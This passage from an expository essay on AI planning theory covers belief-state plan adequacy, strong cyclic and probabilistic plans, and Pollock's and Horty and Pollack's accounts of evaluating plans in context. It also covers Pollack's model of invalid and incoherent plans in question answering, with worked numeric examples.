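A natural definition of adequacy rejects this plan. Sardina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2006) examine this definition in *On the Limits of Planning over Belief States under Strict Uncertainty*. It says that a plan works if the agent stops when it believes the goal holds, or if it performs an action and the rest of the plan works for every result the action could have. They prove that any plan that passes has a maximum number of steps. If a plan had no maximum, the tree of its possible runs would be infinite. Since each action has only finitely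 many results, one branch would have to go on forever without reaching the goal. The chopping loop fails because the agent's beliefs don't rule out that it will find the tree it is chopping still standing after every chop.

The definition leaves out the fact that every tree falls eventually. Sardina and colleagues restore it by describing the possible worlds themselves. The tree needs one chop in one world, two in another, and so on, but it never needs infinitely many. The loop therefore finishes in every world, even though no single number of chops is enough for all of them. Levesque's condition also applies to each possible start separately, so the loop satisfies it.

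The plan depends on the agent checking whether the tree is down. Lespérance and colleagues prove that an agent that can't check is unable to achieve the goal in their sense. Some number of chops would fell the tree, but the agent would never know that it had finished. An agent that can check must also do so, and the language-model agents tested on servers and blocks rarely did.

### A door that opens on 80% of tries

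So far only the starting facts have been uncertain, and the actions have always worked. Suppose the traveller must also pass through a door that opens when she scans her boarding pass. It opens on 80% of tries, and each try is independent of the others. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan for actions with uncertain results:

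- A **weak plan** has some chance of reaching the goal.
- A **strong plan** reaches the goal whatever results its actions have, without open-ended repetition.
- A **strong cyclic plan** may repeat steps, but wherever it can lead the agent, continuing to follow it can still reach the goal. Whenever it does end, the goal holds.

These definitions depend only on what can happen, not on how likely it is. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1995) use probabilities instead in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*. Their planner, Buridan, accepts a plan if the probability of reaching the goal is at least a threshold the user chooses.

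If the traveller tries the door up to $n$ times, she gets through with probability $1 - 0.2^n$. For three tries this is $1 - 0.008 = 0.992$. The table applies a 95% threshold to five plans for the door, one of which uses a staffed lane that is always open. Every strong plan also meets the two weaker definitions, so the last column gives only the strictest definition each plan meets.

| Plan | Chance of getting through | Passes 95%? | Kind of plan |
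|---|---|---|---|
| Scan once | 80% | No | Weak |
| Scan up to twice | 96% | Yes | Weak |
| Scan up to three times | 99.2% | Yes | Weak |
| Scan until the door opens | 100%, with no limit on tries | Yes | Strong cyclic |
| Scan once, then use the staffed lane if the door stays shut | 100% | Yes | Strong |

Three tries easily meet the threshold, but about eight travellers in a thousand will still be outside. Ten tries leave about one in ten million outside, and no fixed number of tries guarantees that every traveller gets in. A traveller who keeps scanning until the door opens needs 1.25 tries on average. An endless run of failures has probability zero but is still possible, so this plan is strong cyclic and not strong.

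A strong cyclic plan guarantees that the traveller gets through eventually, but that may be too late for her flight. If the door opened on only 1% of tries, scanning until it opened would still be a strong cyclic plan, but she would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of getting through. With ten minutes before boarding closes and five seconds per try, her chance is about 70%. The weak plan of three tries at the original door is far better.

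The percentages also depend on the assumption that tries are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that staff have bolted the door for the day, and otherwise it opens on 80% of tries. Three tries now succeed with probability $0.95 \times 0.992$, or 94.2%, which is below the threshold. More tries can't fix this, because the total never reaches 95%. The loop is no longer strong cyclic either, since no number of scans will get a traveller through a bolted door. After three failures, the chance that the door is bolted has risen from 5% to about 87%, so she should use the staffed lane.

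Belle gives a similar example with a tree. The agent puts a probability of 0.4 on a wooden tree that needs one chop, 0.4 on a wooden tree that needs two, and 0.2 on a metal tree that chopping doesn't affect. The chopping loop works for both wooden trees, which have a total probability of 0.8, so it passes a threshold of 0.7. But if the tree is metal, the agent chops forever. A single probability of success doesn't distinguish this plan from one that fails quickly and leaves the agent free to try something else. It also leaves out the time and resources each try takes, which matter when the agent has other plans to keep.

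### Is knowledge too much to ask?

Nearly every plan people make seems to fail Levesque's condition. The traveller doesn't know that her train to the airport will run, or that fog won't ground the flight. She leaves home anyway, and nobody would call her plan inadequate for that reason. The philosopher John Pollock raises this objection in *Planning Agents*. He concludes that the criteria for an adequate plan have to change, because people plan all the time even though no plan for the real world is certain to work.

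A defender of the condition can answer that "know" has a technical meaning here. An agent knows whatever is true in all the situations it considers possible, so if the model contains no train failures, the traveller knows that the train will run. Lespérance and colleagues don't require the actual situation to be among those the agent considers possible, so what an agent "knows" in their theory can be false. This answer protects the formula but doesn't help much in judging plans. Whether the traveller's plan passes would depend on whether the designer included train failures in the model. If the designer did, a one-in-a-million chance of failure would count against the plan as much as a one-in-two chance.

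Belle's approach is more convincing. He doesn't require the agent to know that the plan will work, only to believe it to a degree of at least some number $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 restores the original requirement that the agent know, at least when sensing is exact. Levesque had left open how his account would handle a noisy sensor. Belle also doubts that there is one preferred definition of correctness, since robotics researchers often plan only for the more likely situations.

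But lowering $\kappa$ relaxes only the demand that the agent know its plan will reach the goal. Suppose the screen is broken and the flight has left from gate A on nine days out of ten. "Walk to gate A" has a 90% chance of success, and the traveller may reasonably try it. "Walk to whichever gate the flight is leaving from" would always succeed if she could follow it, but she can't because she doesn't know which gate that is, and accepting more risk doesn't change that. The objection therefore works against the demand for certainty about the outcome, but not against the demand that the agent know its next step.

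Some requirements do justify insisting on knowledge. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* defends the principle that if a condition is necessary for an action, knowing that the condition holds is necessary too. Suppose an airline must never send a suitcase on a flight without its owner. Staff who load suitcases whenever they are 95% sure the owner is on board will eventually break the rule. To be certain of keeping it, they have to wait until they know. The traveller may accept missing a flight now and then, so her plan doesn't have to meet the same standard.

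In the theories based on knowledge, learning only removes possibilities, which creates a separate difficulty. If the traveller has ruled out every gate except A and B and the screen shows gate C, no possibilities are left. By the definition, she then knows everything, including that her plan will work. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) instead defines knowing how to achieve a goal in terms of beliefs that the agent can revise. On this kind of account, the traveller can set out with a reasonable plan for two gates, see gate C on the screen, and stop believing that the plan will get her on board.

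## Buying a book on a trip already planned

Suppose a trip to town takes 10 units of money and effort combined. Buying a book there takes 2 more, and the book is worth 5 to the buyer. If she goes only for the book, she spends 12 on something worth 5 and loses 7. If she is already going to see the dentist, she spends the 10 either way, so the book takes only 2 more and she gains 3. Unlike in the airport example, nothing here is uncertain, and the plan gets her the book in both cases. Whether it is good enough depends on what else she plans to do.

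### What an option adds

J. F. Horty and Martha Pollack analysed this kind of case in *Evaluating New Options in the Context of Existing Plans* (2001). (Martha Pollack is the computer scientist who gave the example of the caller trying to reach Kathy in hospital. The philosopher John Pollock, whose argument comes next, is a different person.) They measure the cost of an option by what it adds to the cost of the plans the agent already holds. With $C$ for those plans, $P$ for the new option and $\kappa$ for cost, the formula is:

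$$\kappa(P \mid C) = \kappa(C + P) - \kappa(C)$$

Adding the book to the buyer's plans costs an extra 12 − 10 = 2. She should add it if it is worth more than 2 to her, whatever it would have cost on a separate trip.

Existing plans can also make an option more expensive. Martha Pollack's *Agents for Dynamic Plan Management* (2001) describes an agent who is going to the airport tomorrow afternoon and hasn't decided between a taxi and a cheaper shuttle van. Somebody invites the agent to a lunchtime meeting. If the meeting is at the office and likely to run late, attending may rule out the van, so the meeting has to be worth at least the difference between the two fares. If the meeting is at an airport hotel, the agent is already going that way and might attend even if the meeting wouldn't justify a separate trip.

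The agent's plan in this example is only partly specified, so comparing fares makes sense only if the undecided part is priced at its cheapest option. The cheapest way to the airport is the van if the agent skips the meeting and the taxi if it attends. An agent that had already settled on the taxi would pay no extra fare by staying late at the office for the meeting.

A low cost isn't enough if the new option conflicts with existing plans. Martha Pollack treats compatibility as a separate task, and her algorithms also identify any extra constraints the agent must accept to make the plans fit together. If the bookshop closes at noon and the buyer's dentist appointment lasts until one, the buyer can still get the book, but she has to go to the shop first.

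### Costs known only within bounds

An agent often can't say exactly what its plans will cost. Horty and Martha Pollack allow for this by working with ranges. Suppose the van costs between 20 and 25 and the taxi between 40 and 50. Then the late meeting adds at least 40 − 25 = 15 and at most 50 − 20 = 30. In general, if the existing plans cost between $c^-$ and $c^+$, and the combined plans cost between $d^-$ and $d^+$, then:

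$$d^- - c^+ \;\le\; \kappa(P \mid C) \;\le\; d^+ - c^-$$

The agent can accept a meeting worth 35 and decline one worth 10 without more information. It needs to look up the fares only if the meeting is worth between 15 and 30. Martha Pollack reports that she and Horty developed an *anytime algorithm* for these evaluations, which can give an answer whenever the agent interrupts it and a better one if it runs longer.

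This method works best if the agent cancels the parts that the two plans share before subtracting their cost ranges. Otherwise, the cost of the book can look more uncertain than it is. Suppose the trip to town costs between 8 and 12, depending on traffic, and the book adds exactly 2. The buyer will meet the same traffic with or without the book, so the difference is always 2, which is less than the 5 the book is worth. Subtracting the trip's range from the combined plan's range of 10 to 14 instead puts the cost of the book between −2 and 6. That range includes 5, so it doesn't settle whether the book is worth buying.

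Martha Pollack's group built the calculation into a prototype assistant for managing an academic's teaching, meetings and editing. The assistant can compare a plan's cost, given the user's other commitments, with a threshold and tell the user the result. *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) lists assessing alternatives as one task in managing plans, alongside monitoring the surroundings and coordinating with other agents.

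### Why John Pollock evaluates plans and not actions

Horty and Martha Pollack take the existing plans as given and ask what to add. John Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, asks what would justify an agent in holding any set of plans at all. He starts from classical decision theory, in which an agent compares single actions by their *expected value*. This is the value of each possible outcome, $U(O)$, weighted by its probability if the agent performs the action:

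$$EV(A) = \sum_{O} U(O) \cdot \mathrm{prob}(O \mid A)$$

The theory recommends an action if no alternative has a higher expected value. John Pollock objects that actions affect one another's value, so an agent can't always choose them one at a time. One of his examples is a delivery robot with a low battery. Considered separately, the best order may be to recharge before delivering its package, and the best charging station may be a cheap one across town. But if the robot also has an afternoon's work to do across town, combining these two choices makes the package very late.

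He also describes an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit in the truck, but carrying them together may damage the springs. To put numbers on the example, suppose delivering the gold is worth 100, delivering the silver is worth 80, a trip costs 10 and the expected damage from overloading is 40.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
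| Take only the silver | 70 |
| Take only the gold | 90 |
| Take both on one trip | 130 |
| Take the gold, then come back for the silver | 160 |

The overloaded trip has the highest expected value of the three single trips, but the best choice is a pair of trips, neither of which has the highest expected value on its own. John Pollock concludes that rational agents should choose among plans, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

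### Why there may be no best plan

The old rule, applied to plans, is to choose the one with the highest expected value. To use it, an agent needs to know which plans are alternatives to one another. John Pollock considers an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. It could deliver to both, but nobody needs the second copy. He says two plans *compete weakly* if combining them gives a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone.

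This doesn't sort plans into separate sets so that an agent can pick one from each. Suppose a bride wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. She is considering a borrowed necklace, a blue scarf, and a brooch that is both borrowed and blue. The brooch competes with both the necklace and the scarf, but the necklace and the scarf don't compete with each other.

So John Pollock tries a rule that doesn't need such sets. An agent may adopt a plan if no weak competitor has a higher expected value. Suppose the copy is worth 12, less 2 if the robot delivers it to office 1 or 4 if it delivers it to office 2. The office 1 plan then has a value of 10 and the office 2 plan has a value of 8. But the robot could also deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery, which is worth another 5. This longer plan has a value of 13 and still competes with the office 1 plan, so the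 office 1 plan fails the test. The longer plan fails too, because delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 15. Adding another errand to the office 2 plan can reverse the order again. If there is always another worthwhile errand to add, every plan has a better competitor and the robot isn't allowed to adopt any of them.

The robot could compare the two offices with the rest of its plans held fixed, so that it recharges in both cases or in neither. Office 1 is then better by 2 either way. John Pollock's own solution is close to this. A stricter rule would leave the battery out of the comparison because it has nothing to do with the document. Pollock argues against banning such combinations because delivering the gold and delivering the silver are also unrelated goals. If plans for unrelated goals could not be combined, the two-trip plan would be excluded and the overloaded truck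 would be sent.

A plan can't grow if it already covers everything the agent will ever do. John Pollock calls such a plan *universal*. No realistic agent could construct one, so agents can't compare universal plans by expected value, although Pollock agrees that this approach seems plausible at first. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for $2^{300}$ possible situations, or about $10^{90}$. By an estimate Pollock cites, the universe has only $10^{78}$ elementary particles.

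Real agents also learn things and acquire new goals as they go. A planetary rover may discover that sand of a certain colour is too loose to drive on, or see a sandstorm coming and need shelter. It can't redo all its planning every time, so it makes *local* plans, which are small, serve particular goals, and can always be extended.

In *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, John Pollock (2003) adds that even if optimality could be defined for plans, it would be unreasonable to require agents to find optimal ones. He supports this in *Against Optimality* by arguing that an agent's reasoning about a complex world generally never finishes, because there is always more to infer and another plan to consider. The agent has to act at some point, and it can only act on the best plan it has found so far.

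### Improving the plans an agent already has

John Pollock calls his replacement *locally global planning*. Combine all the plans that an agent has adopted and not yet carried out into one *master plan*, $M$. This is much smaller than a universal plan, because it covers only the circumstances that its parts mention. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions. The agent judges a new local plan by the difference it makes to the master plan, which he calls its *marginal expected value*:

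$$MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) - EV(M)$$

This is the same kind of subtraction that Horty and Martha Pollack use for costs, but it also includes benefits and probabilities. If seeing the dentist is worth 30, the buyer's master plan is worth 20 before she thinks of the book and 23 afterwards, so the book's marginal expected value is 3.

Adding plans isn't always enough. A robot truck that has a plan to refuel at one station and then hears of a cheaper one shouldn't go to both. An agent that first planned to carry the gold and silver together has to drop that plan and add two others. John Pollock therefore applies the test to *changes*, where a change can delete several plans and add several more. With $M \Delta C$ for the master plan after change $C$, an agent is justified in making the change if and only if:

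$$EV(M \Delta C) > EV(M)$$

The agent starts with an empty master plan, considers a change, makes it if it passes this test, and goes on to consider another, with no final step. *Plans And Decisions* (John Pollock, 2005) likewise describes decision-making as "a non-terminating process without a precise target".

For this to be practical, an agent can't recalculate its whole life whenever it plans a sandwich. John Pollock relies on four assumptions, each of which may fail in particular cases:

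- Rough local plans, made by working backwards from valuable goals, usually have positive expected value.
- The value of two plans combined is usually the sum of their separate values.
- The agent can find the exceptions with a feasible amount of reasoning.
- It can often repair a clash with small changes, such as putting the steps in a different order.

The book is an exception to both of the first two assumptions. As a separate plan, buying it has a value of −7. Adding that to 20 gives 13, but the true total is 23. John Pollock's sketch has the agent search mainly for ways plans damage each other, but here one plan helps the other. An agent that discarded every plan with a negative value by itself would reject the book before checking it against the trip. To find plans like this, the agent also has to look through its existing plans for costs that a new goal could share.

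The same test can justify preparing for goals that the agent doesn't have yet. John Pollock's example is a traveller in tiger country who packs a gun in case she meets a tiger. She can value the plan by multiplying the value of escaping by the probability of meeting a tiger. Carrying the gun may improve her master plan even though she will probably never need it.

### Good enough for now

The economist Herbert Simon had already proposed that agents should *satisfice*, meaning look for a satisfactory option rather than the best one. The agent sets a threshold and accepts a plan that reaches it. John Pollock says his own proposal differs in two ways. His agent may provisionally accept any plan that is better than doing nothing, and it should replace that plan if it discovers a better one.

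Suppose the hospital delivery robot is a satisficer with a threshold of ten minutes. It rejects the two-hour route by the goods lift and accepts an eight-minute route. On John Pollock's reading of Simon, it keeps that route even if it then notices one that takes six minutes. A robot that followed Pollock's own account would adopt the two-hour route if it had found nothing else and a late parcel was better than none. It would then switch to the eight-minute route, and later to the six-minute one.

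John Pollock is surely right on the second point, as long as the value of the change accounts for anything lost by switching. If the robot already knows the faster route and loses nothing by taking it, it has no reason to stay with the slower one. His low bar for adopting a plan is harder to accept as a complete standard. A pharmacist who needs the parcel within ten minutes won't consider the two-hour route good enough, even if the robot had nothing better. The robot can keep improving its master plan and still not meet her limit.

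The test also doesn't settle how long an agent should think before it acts. Suppose the agent with the gold and silver thinks first of the overloaded trip. With an empty master plan, the change is worth 130, so the trip passes the test and the agent drives off. Another minute of thought would have produced the two-trip plan, which is worth 30 more. John Pollock can reply that the agent acted on the best plan it had, but that doesn't settle whether it should have stopped thinking when it did. Doyle and Wellman, in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, get closer to an answer for plans that already exist. They propose revising part of a plan only if finding and revising that part has higher expected utility than using the plan as it stands. This counts the effort of looking for an improvement as well as the improvement's value.

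### Can small improvements leave an agent stuck?

An agent that always improves its plans may still end up with poor ones. Suppose the buyer has three errands in the east town, each worth 6 after its own costs, and the trip costs 10, so her plan is worth 8. In the west town, which also costs 10 to visit, the same errands would be worth 8 each. Visiting both towns would cost 20.

| Errands moved to the west town | Value of the errands | Cost of travel | Total |
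|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| One | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Two | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| All three | 24 | 10 | 14 |

If she considers moving one errand at a time, the first move lowers the plan's value from 8 to 0, so she rejects it and never reaches the plan worth 14.

This doesn't refute John Pollock's principle as he states it. A single change can delete three plans and add three others, so moving all the errands together counts as one change, and it passes the test with a gain of 6. But the buyer has to think of that change first. Pollock says that a complete theory must explain how agents select the changes they consider. He tentatively suggests that they build individual local plans and adjust any existing plans that clash with them. That would work here if the buyer built a plan for a day out in the west town, but not if she built a separate plan for each errand.

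If the claim that no change improves a plan covers every possible change, only an optimal master plan can satisfy it. If it covers only the changes the agent tried, the plan worth 8 satisfies it too. Anyone judging a plan therefore needs to know which changes the agent considered, and in particular whether it tried replacing several plans at once.

Existing plans can also make a bad situation look acceptable. Suppose the dentist's appointment is worth only 4, so the trip loses 6. Adding the book reduces the loss to 3, and its cost in context is still only 2, so the book is worth buying under both formulas. But staying at home would reduce the loss to zero, and she can still avoid the 10 for the trip because she hasn't left the house. Cost in context is the right measure for the book if she is definitely going to town, but it doesn't justify the trip.

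### The objection from complete policies

A decision theorist could accept everything about the gold and the silver and still defend optimality by comparing complete policies, which John Pollock calls universal plans. Nobody can add an errand to a complete policy, so the argument about the two offices doesn't apply. If there are finitely many policies, at least one has the highest expected value. To answer the decision theorist, Pollock has to rely on his other claim, that agents couldn't find the best policy and so nobody can require them to find it.

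He supports it with a puzzle. There are 300 blocks on a table and a numbered button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. Each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. On each of 300 turns, the player can press a button or do nothing. Between turns, the player can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

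John Pollock says that people quickly find the optimal plan, which is to press each button once and never pay to look. He surveyed the decision-theoretic planners of the time and found that none could solve the puzzle. He calculates that a complete policy would have to cover more than $10^{744}$ states of knowledge, too many to write out.

The example also supports his opponent's view. The first press of any button removes the block with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns $55 on average and costs $2, for a gain of $53. A second press of the same button can help only if the block is still there, in which case the block must be greasy and the press gains at most $8. So no press can gain more than $53 on average, and no policy can average more than 300 × $53 = $15,900. Pressing each button once achieves that average, which shows that the plan is as good as the best complete policy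 without listing the policies.

So a best policy can exist, and people can sometimes recognise it, even when nobody can list all the alternatives. When the best policy is unknown, an upper limit may still be useful. If a judge can show that no policy gains more than $15,900, and the agent's plan gains $15,500, then a better plan could add at most $400. John Pollock's argument counts against requiring agents to search for the optimum, but a judge can still use the optimum as a measure.

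He has a better reply when the decision theorist makes the problem small enough to solve. He points out that the best policy for a small problem may not be part of the best policy for a larger one that includes it. Overloading the truck is the best of the three single-trip options, but it is a mistake if a second trip is possible. Anyone who claims that a policy is optimal therefore has to describe the problem, including the actions and sources of value it leaves out.

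The decision theorist can similarly object that the master plan's expected value depends on what the agent will do in all the circumstances the plan doesn't mention. The buyer values her trip at 20 assuming she will come home afterwards, although her plan, "go to town, see the dentist, buy the book", doesn't include the journey back. To value an unfinished plan, she needs at least a rough forecast of her own later choices. This forecast can be much less detailed than a complete policy, but if it is wrong, a change that seems to improve her plans may make them worse.

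## The mail-file plan: when an observer knows the agent is wrong

A computer user wants to prevent Tom from reading his mail file, and asks how to set its permissions to "faculty-read only". That setting blocks ordinary users outside the faculty, but Tom is the system manager, who can read files regardless of their permissions. If the person answering just supplies the command, the user will type it and Tom will still be able to read the file.

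The example comes from the 1986 paper in which Martha Pollack also described the caller trying to reach Kathy in hospital. The traveller at the airport knew that she didn't know her gate. This user thinks his plan is fine, but the observer who answers his question knows it is wrong.

Question-answering programs of the time couldn't represent this situation properly. James Allen's influential program, for instance, inferred that a user wanted to perform an action if he wanted one of its preconditions to be true. Pollack points out that this rule doesn't specify who believes that the condition is a precondition. If only the observer believes it, the user may have no such action in mind. If the user believes it, the observer needs a way to find that out. Allen's program used a single set of beliefs about actions for both the observer and the user.

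### Six conditions for having a plan

Pollack instead defines having a plan entirely by what the agent believes and intends. An agent has a plan to reach a goal by performing a set of acts if:

1. He believes that he can perform each act.
2. He believes that performing the acts will achieve the goal.
3. He believes that each act plays a role in the plan.
4. He intends to perform each act.
5. He intends to perform them as a way of achieving the goal.
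6. He intends each act to play a role in the plan.

The user meets all six conditions. None of them depends on what permissions actually do, so he has a plan even though it won't keep Tom out.

Pollack grants that requiring these beliefs may be slightly too strong. Someone who tried the setting without being sure it would work would fail condition 2, although most people would say he had a plan. The conditions also describe a single moment and leave out how an agent stays committed to a plan over time, which the next case covers. Pollack thinks this omission matters little in question answering, because the world rarely changes enough in the meantime to make the user reconsider.

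To play a role in a plan, an act must generate another act or help make that possible. One act *generates* another if the agent does the second by doing the first. Typing the delete command in a mail program generates deleting the current message, and the user needn't do anything else. An act *enables* generation if it creates the circumstances needed for one act to generate another. Typing "HEADER 15" makes message 15 the current one, so it enables the user to delete it with the delete command, but he still has to type that command.

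Generation is a relation between particular acts, each performed by someone at some time, not between kinds of act. For example, Pollack typed the delete command while writing her paper but deleted nothing, because she wasn't typing it to a mail program.

Her formal definition covers only *simple plans*, in which the agent believes that each act generates the next. At time $t_1$, agent $G$ has a simple plan to do $\alpha_n$ at time $t_2$ by doing $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_{n-1}$ if and only if:

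$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{Bel}(G,\ \mathrm{Exec}(\alpha_i, G, t_2),\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n\\
&\mathrm{Bel}(G,\ \mathrm{Gen}(\alpha_i, \alpha_{i+1}, G, t_2),\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n-1\\
&\mathrm{Int}(G,\ \alpha_i,\ t_2,\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n\\
&\mathrm{Int}(G,\ \mathrm{by}(\alpha_i, \alpha_{i+1}),\ t_2,\ t_1) && \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n-1
\end{aligned}
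$$

$\mathrm{Bel}$ and $\mathrm{Int}$ stand for believing and intending. $\mathrm{Exec}$ means that the agent can perform an act, $\mathrm{Gen}$ means that one act generates another, and $\mathrm{by}$ means doing one act in order to do another. In the mail-file plan, $\alpha_1$ is setting the permissions, $\alpha_2$ is keeping Tom out, and $n$ is 2. The user therefore believes that he can set the permissions, that he can keep Tom out, and that setting the permissions will keep Tom out. He intends to set the permissions, to keep Tom out, and to keep Tom out by setting the permissions.

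All the acts in a simple plan happen at the same time, which excludes most of the plans in the earlier cases. For example, unstacking block C from block A enables the arm to pick up A but doesn't generate picking it up. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, add that Pollack's account assumes the agent has a complete recipe. They describe Kate, who buys a bicycle in pieces and knows only that the assembly instructions are in the box. We can reasonably say she plans to build it, so they extend the definition to agents who still have to find out how.

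### When a plan is invalid

A simple plan is *invalid*, in Pollack's sense, if it contains a false belief and the agent therefore can't carry out at least one of the intentions in it. The user can set the permissions, but his third belief is false because setting them won't generate keeping Tom out. He therefore can't keep Tom out *by* setting them, even if Tom is on holiday and never tries to open the file. Validity here depends on the facts, rather than on a task file as it did in Blocksworld.

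Like the robot's route on an old map, the plan meets an internal standard and fails only by an external one, **the facts that the agent has wrong**. The user never adopted this external standard, but it is easy to defend because he wants Tom kept out of the file, and merely believing that Tom is out wouldn't satisfy him. If he learned the facts, he would reject the plan because it doesn't achieve his own goal, but he might not reject it for breaking a rule he never accepted.

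### What the observer should reply

The observer has no direct access to the facts either, so she compares the beliefs she attributes to the user with her own. If she thinks he is wrong to believe he can perform an act, she judges that act *unexecutable*. If she thinks he is wrong to believe that one act will generate the next, she judges the plan *ill-formed*. A plan can have either fault or both.

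With one act and one goal, she has three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight combinations of answers. The replies in the table adapt and extend Pollack's.

| Would the setting keep Tom out? | Can the user set it? | Can he keep Tom out at all? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Here is the command. |
| Yes | Yes | No | (impossible) |
| Yes | No | Yes | You can't set that, but a password-protected subdirectory will keep Tom out. |
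| Yes | No | No | You can't set that, and you have no other way to keep Tom out. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Here is the command, but it won't keep Tom out. Something else will. |
| No | Yes | No | Here is the command, but neither it nor anything else will keep Tom out. |
| No | No | Yes | You can't set that, and it wouldn't keep Tom out if you could. Something else will. |
| No | No | No | You can't set that, it wouldn't help, and nothing else will. |

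Only the first plan is valid. The second row is impossible because of how the two relations fit together:

$$\mathrm{Exec}(\alpha, G, t) \wedge \mathrm{Gen}(\alpha, \beta, G, t) \rightarrow \mathrm{Exec}(\beta, G, t)$$

If the user can set the permissions, and setting them would keep Tom out, then he can keep Tom out. Each of these three claims can be true or false, and the other seven combinations are all consistent. A plan can be ill-formed even when the user can achieve its goal, because he may have chosen the wrong means.

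Pollack notes that the reply depends on relevance and salience as well as the verdict. The observer might omit the command if it won't keep Tom out, or include it anyway in case the user wants the setting for some other reason.

### Plans that make no sense to the observer

Suppose someone says he wants to talk to Kathy and therefore needs to find out how to stand on his head. The observer knows his whole plan, because he has told her the goal, the act and the connection between them. He meets Pollack's six conditions, but the observer doesn't believe the act will lead to the goal. By the definitions so far, his plan is ill-formed, like the plan of the caller who phones the hospital after Kathy has gone home.

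But the observer can tell that caller why his plan won't work. She can't do the same for the man who wants to stand on his head, because she has no idea why he expects it to help. Pollack calls such a request *incoherent* and thinks "Huh?" is a reasonable reply to it.

The mail-file request can also be incoherent. Suppose Tom is a member of the faculty, not the system manager, and the observer believes that the user knows this. The user is now proposing to keep Tom out with a setting that lets Tom in. As before, the user believes that the setting will keep Tom out and the observer doesn't, but now she can't explain his belief.

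Pollack therefore requires the observer to find a further belief that explains why the user expects one act to generate the other. This belief has the form $\mathrm{CGen}(\alpha, \beta, C)$, meaning that acts of type $\alpha$ generate acts of type $\beta$ whenever condition $C$ holds. The observer believes that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out if that person is neither in the group nor the system manager. From this, the observer can construct two explanations of the original request.

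- **The user is wrong about Tom.** He knows both conditions but doesn't know that Tom is the system manager. She should tell him about Tom's job.
- **The user is wrong about permissions.** He has never heard that the system manager is exempt. She should tell him about the exemption.

If the observer thinks the user is missing both facts, she should tell him both. Each explanation comes from an inference rule. One rule lets her attribute her own general belief to him, and the other lets her attribute a version with one condition missing. She can attribute a belief only if she has no reason to think he believes the opposite.

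Read literally, the rule for missing conditions is too permissive, because it would also let the observer drop the condition that Tom isn't in the group. In her account, the user would then believe that the setting keeps out everyone except the system manager, even faculty members, and the plan that Pollack calls incoherent would be merely ill-formed. To avoid this, the observer has to assume that the user understands what "faculty-read" means. The boundary between ill-formed and incoherent plans therefore depends partly on which mistakes she thinks someone could make.

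The explanation can also be false without making the plan invalid. Suppose the user wrongly thinks that permissions stop even the system manager, but Tom is really a student. The permissions will still keep Tom out, so every belief in the plan itself is true.

### SPIRIT, and choosing between explanations

Pollack implemented this model in SPIRIT, a program that answered questions about computer mail. Her dissertation, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, expands the name as "System for Plan Inference that Reasons about Invalidities Too". SPIRIT inferred the plan behind a question, evaluated it and generated a simulated reply. It could not work out what was relevant, so it always gave the most complete answer it could. Pollack built it as a demonstration and implemented only a few key examples. It shows that a program can carry out the reasoning, but not how often real users' questions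 would fit the model.

When several explanations fit, as with the user who may be wrong about Tom or about permissions, the observer needs a way to choose. Konolige and Pollack (1989), in *Ascribing Plans to Agents*, treat the attribution of beliefs and intentions as *defeasible* reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Their system of arguments can include explicit reasons for preferring one attribution to another. For example, if the user had complained last week about "Tom, our system manager", the observer would have a reason to think the user was wrong about permissions and not about Tom's job. Appelt and Pollack (1992), in *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, recast the model to choose between competing explanations using numerical weights on the inferences.

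Konolige and Pollack's system also doesn't assume that the agent's plan is correct from the observer's point of view. They say earlier formal accounts of plan recognition had to assume this. Others kept the assumption to make the problem manageable. A later chapter by Kautz, for instance, concentrates on correct plans and an observer with complete knowledge of the domain. The assumption can lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. If she only saw the user type the command and took his plan to be correct, she couldn't conclude that he was trying to keep Tom out. She would have to find a goal that the command does achieve, such as hiding the file from students.

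### When the observer is the one who is wrong

Pollack assumes in a footnote that the observer always takes her own beliefs to be complete and correct, so in the model only the user can be wrong. Pollack considers this reasonable for a question-answering system, which presumably knows its subject better than the people asking. She adds that more general conversational systems must drop this assumption and sometimes revise their own beliefs when they find a disagreement.

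Suppose Tom handed the manager's job to someone else yesterday, and the user has heard about it but the observer hasn't. The user's plan is valid, but the observer judges it ill-formed. She can tell from her comparison that they disagree, but not which of them is mistaken. Her verdict is about the facts, so it is wrong however confident she was. If her opinion were the standard, the user's plan would really have been inadequate until somebody told her about Tom.

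Assuming her beliefs are complete causes a different error. "You have no way to keep Tom out" is a claim about every possible method, but she may only mean that she doesn't know one. As with unsolvable tasks in Blocksworld, failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists.

An observer who allows for her own mistakes can treat the user's plan as evidence of whether Tom is still the system manager. Suppose she is 90% sure that he is, and thinks that users get such things right nine times in ten. She also knows that this user has heard of the manager's exemption, so his plan shows that he believes Tom isn't the manager. The probability that Tom is the manager and the user is wrong is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the probability that Tom isn't the manager and the user is right is also $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Her confidence should therefore fall from 90% to 50%. If the user works in Tom's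 office and is more reliable than that, she should think that she is probably wrong.

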